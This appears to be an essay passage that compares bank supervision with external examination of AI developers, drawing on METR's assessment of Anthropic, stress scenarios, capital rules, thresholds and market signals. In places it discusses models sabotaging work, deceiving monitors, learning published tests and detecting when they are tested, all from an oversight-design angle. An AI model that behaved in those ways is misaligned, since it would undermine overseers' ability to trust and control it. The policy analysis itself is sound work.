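Anthropic's August claim and METR's later estimate also use different baselines, so both could be true. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared the rate of progress with the rate in an earlier period. Suppose progress is now twice the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI is speeding it up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

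An examiner can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject the developer's evidence for it. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results. It found Anthropic's staff survey too small and too coarse to support the conclusion, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

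### Stress scenarios, disaster pricing and capital

METR's assessment resembles an asset quality review, since it examined the present state of one company. A stress test of a developer would start from that state and add a scenario. For example, an examiner could take the best unreleased model, assume progress runs at four times the old rate for a year, and ask whether the company's monitoring would still catch a model that tried to sabotage its work. If the examiner started from the best public model instead, the test would have the same fault as a bank stress test that accepts overstated capital.

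The proposal closest to existing practice concerns banks and markets rather than developers. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests of the financial sector. Both regulators already have power over the firms they would test, and the losses would be measured in pounds. A scenario might assume that many funds use the same AI model and all sell the same bonds on its recommendation, so that each fund's sales lower the price for the others.

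Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, gives its members a fixed set of hypothetical disasters, such as a major hurricane hitting Florida, and each member reports how much it would lose. A regulator could similarly ask firms how much they would lose if the largest AI provider failed for a month. Firms that had run switch-off exercises would have figures to report. For example, withdrawing AI would leave the imaginary insurers Alder and Birch with 1,500 and 40,000 unsettled claims. If each unsettled claim costs $50, they would report losses of $75,000 and $2 million.

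Regulators could also make developers hold capital against the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Suppose a developer must hold $20 billion, or $5 billion if examiners find its safeguards strong. If capital costs 10% a year, strong safeguards save the developer $1.5 billion a year. This would give it a financial reason to improve its safeguards, but also to hide problems from the examiners. The $20 billion would pay for a breach or a long outage, but it would cover only 4% of a $500 billion disaster and would be useless if a disaster killed everyone.

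Supervisors could also borrow from macroprudential supervision, which looks for dangers to the whole financial system. They could track warning indicators across all AI developers, such as the rate of progress, the number of serious incidents and how many hospitals rely on one provider. But each extra indicator adds more false alarms. If 12 independent indicators each give a false alarm in 10% of years, at least one will do so in 72% of years.

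### Losses and thresholds

Bank supervisors can add losses on mortgages to losses on bonds because both are measured in money. Losses from AI outages and thefts can be measured in money too, but there is no agreed unit for a case in which a model deceives its monitors but does no damage. A developer's index score would not solve this, because a model that gains ten points has become more capable but not necessarily more dangerous.

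A bank's capital ratio is useful to supervisors largely because the law specifies what happens when it falls. In the United States, once a bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or take control. AI developers also have thresholds, but they write their own.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for example, more compute. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but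 did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

METR's figures do not settle the question, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values on both sides of the threshold of two. The estimate also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 25% higher than the rate METR used, the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

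The policy also contains an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date. A workable rule would therefore have to specify what a developer must do when the evidence is ambiguous. It could, for instance, treat the threshold as crossed once an examiner puts the chance above 30%.

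### The right to inspect

American law requires regulators to examine every insured bank on site, in most cases every 12 to 18 months, and a bank can't withdraw part of its loan book from the inspection. METR was inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

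In 2026, few legal requirements applied to models that a company used only internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, with access to source code if necessary. These powers apply most clearly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that is only used internally. An inspector who had to wait for a model's release would examine it only after months of internal use, and the company might already have used it to help build its successor.

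Voluntary access has grown in the meantime. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, along with work by two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The terms of access have improved since the summer. Under an earlier agreement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

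An invited examiner still has reasons to soften its criticism. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena has legal force but produces documents only once, whereas bank supervisors return every year.

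### From scenario to outcome, without past disasters

Supervisors have models that convert unemployment into loan losses. For AI, the links between a scenario and its outcome are mostly guesses, as a calculation by Cotra illustrates. Suppose AI has doubled overall progress while compute has grown at its old pace. If compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments:

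speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is consistent with Cotra's estimate, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

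The formula also magnifies any error in the first step. With equal contributions, an overall acceleration of 1.4 implies about three times as much labour. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies anything from 1.4 to 23 times as much. A supervisor who wanted to project next year's progress would have to choose a value in that range. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted.

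Bank models can also be built using records of past failures, and the American data since 1863 include more than 5,000. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If five leading developers have each operated for four years without one, each developer's yearly chance of causing one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Smaller incidents are a partial substitute, but extrapolating from them depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. Suppose ten incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, one causing at least $1 billion will happen about once a century. If they become only five times rarer, it will happen about once every 12 or 13 years. With only ten small incidents a year, it would be hard to tell quickly which rate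 is right.

### False reassurance, rehearsed tests and secrecy

Irish banks passed a European stress test in July 2010 and needed a rescue that autumn, and an AI developer could likewise pass an examination that missed its main weakness. METR's conclusion that the July models posed little catastrophic risk could easily become a headline about safe AI. An examiner can reduce this danger by publishing the scope with the result, as METR did when it disclosed the dropped compute check. An expiry date would also help. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% during an eleven-week assessment, so even a new report partly describes older systems.

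Developers might also train models to pass the tests, as banks can adapt their loan books to a published stress-test model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Examiners can keep some tests secret and compare scores on the secret and published tests. A model that behaves well in 98% of published tests and 80% of secret ones has probably learned the published tests. Secret tests lose much of their value if the model can tell when it is being tested, so examiners also need records of what it did in ordinary work.

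In the same essay, Cotra makes a more basic objection to audits, which is that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that competitors can copy safety methods that work and other scientists can judge the investigators.

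Publication conflicts with commercial secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, particularly if AI development is already too fast. Bank supervision has a similar conflict. After a long dispute over its secret models, the Federal Reserve decided to publish them, while individual borrowers' files stay private.

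Two arrangements would preserve some accountability without revealing the secrets immediately. A second team with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed. The developer could release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, such as 18 months, when it would be less useful to competitors. Outsiders could then score the examiners' old judgments, as epidemiologists score a nowcast against the final count. Neither arrangement would help a reader who needs to know today whether the 80% estimate is sound.

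### Interest rates, share prices and insurance

Before 2008, share prices gave better warning of bank failures than regulatory capital did, so market prices might seem a way around the secrecy. Long-term interest rates are the most natural candidate, because people who doubt that they will be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save. A standard approximation for the interest rate after inflation is:

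real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 1.5%, the real rate is 2.5%. It rises to 4.5% if investors expect AI to raise growth to 3.5%, or if they expect no extra growth but a 2% chance each year that nobody survives. A high rate can therefore reflect an expected boom or catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that low rates are more informative, since they suggest investors expect neither soon. We can infer little from the rise in Treasury yields in the summer of 2026 alone, because those yields also include expected inflation.

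Prices become informative when people who know more can profit by trading, but that mechanism largely fails here. At a real rate of 2.5%, a promise of $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, costs $78. A trader who is sure the rate should be 4.5% values it at only $64 and can sell it short. The trader makes $14 if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. If extinction comes first, the trader can't collect or spend the profit.

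Share prices are even less useful for this purpose. Suppose a developer's share will be worth $100 if humanity survives the year and nothing otherwise. An investor could keep $100 in cash instead, but the cash would also be worthless if nobody survived. The investor should therefore be willing to pay about $100 for the share whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%.

Investors can profit from foreseeing a disaster that most people survive, because cash keeps its value. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion a year and the shareholders' part of it is $0.5 billion, so the share price reflects at most a tenth of the risk.

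Insurance premiums have a similar limit, because a policy pays only up to a maximum and an insurer can run out of money. Within that limit, they can help estimate risk. If an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover against damage by AI agents, it probably puts the yearly chance of a full claim below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and profit.

Premiums also depend on whether many customers would claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $200 million. If all the firms use the same model and would fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital and may refuse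 to sell the cover. A sharp rise in premiums could therefore mean that more firms now rely on one model, even if that model is no more likely to fail than before.
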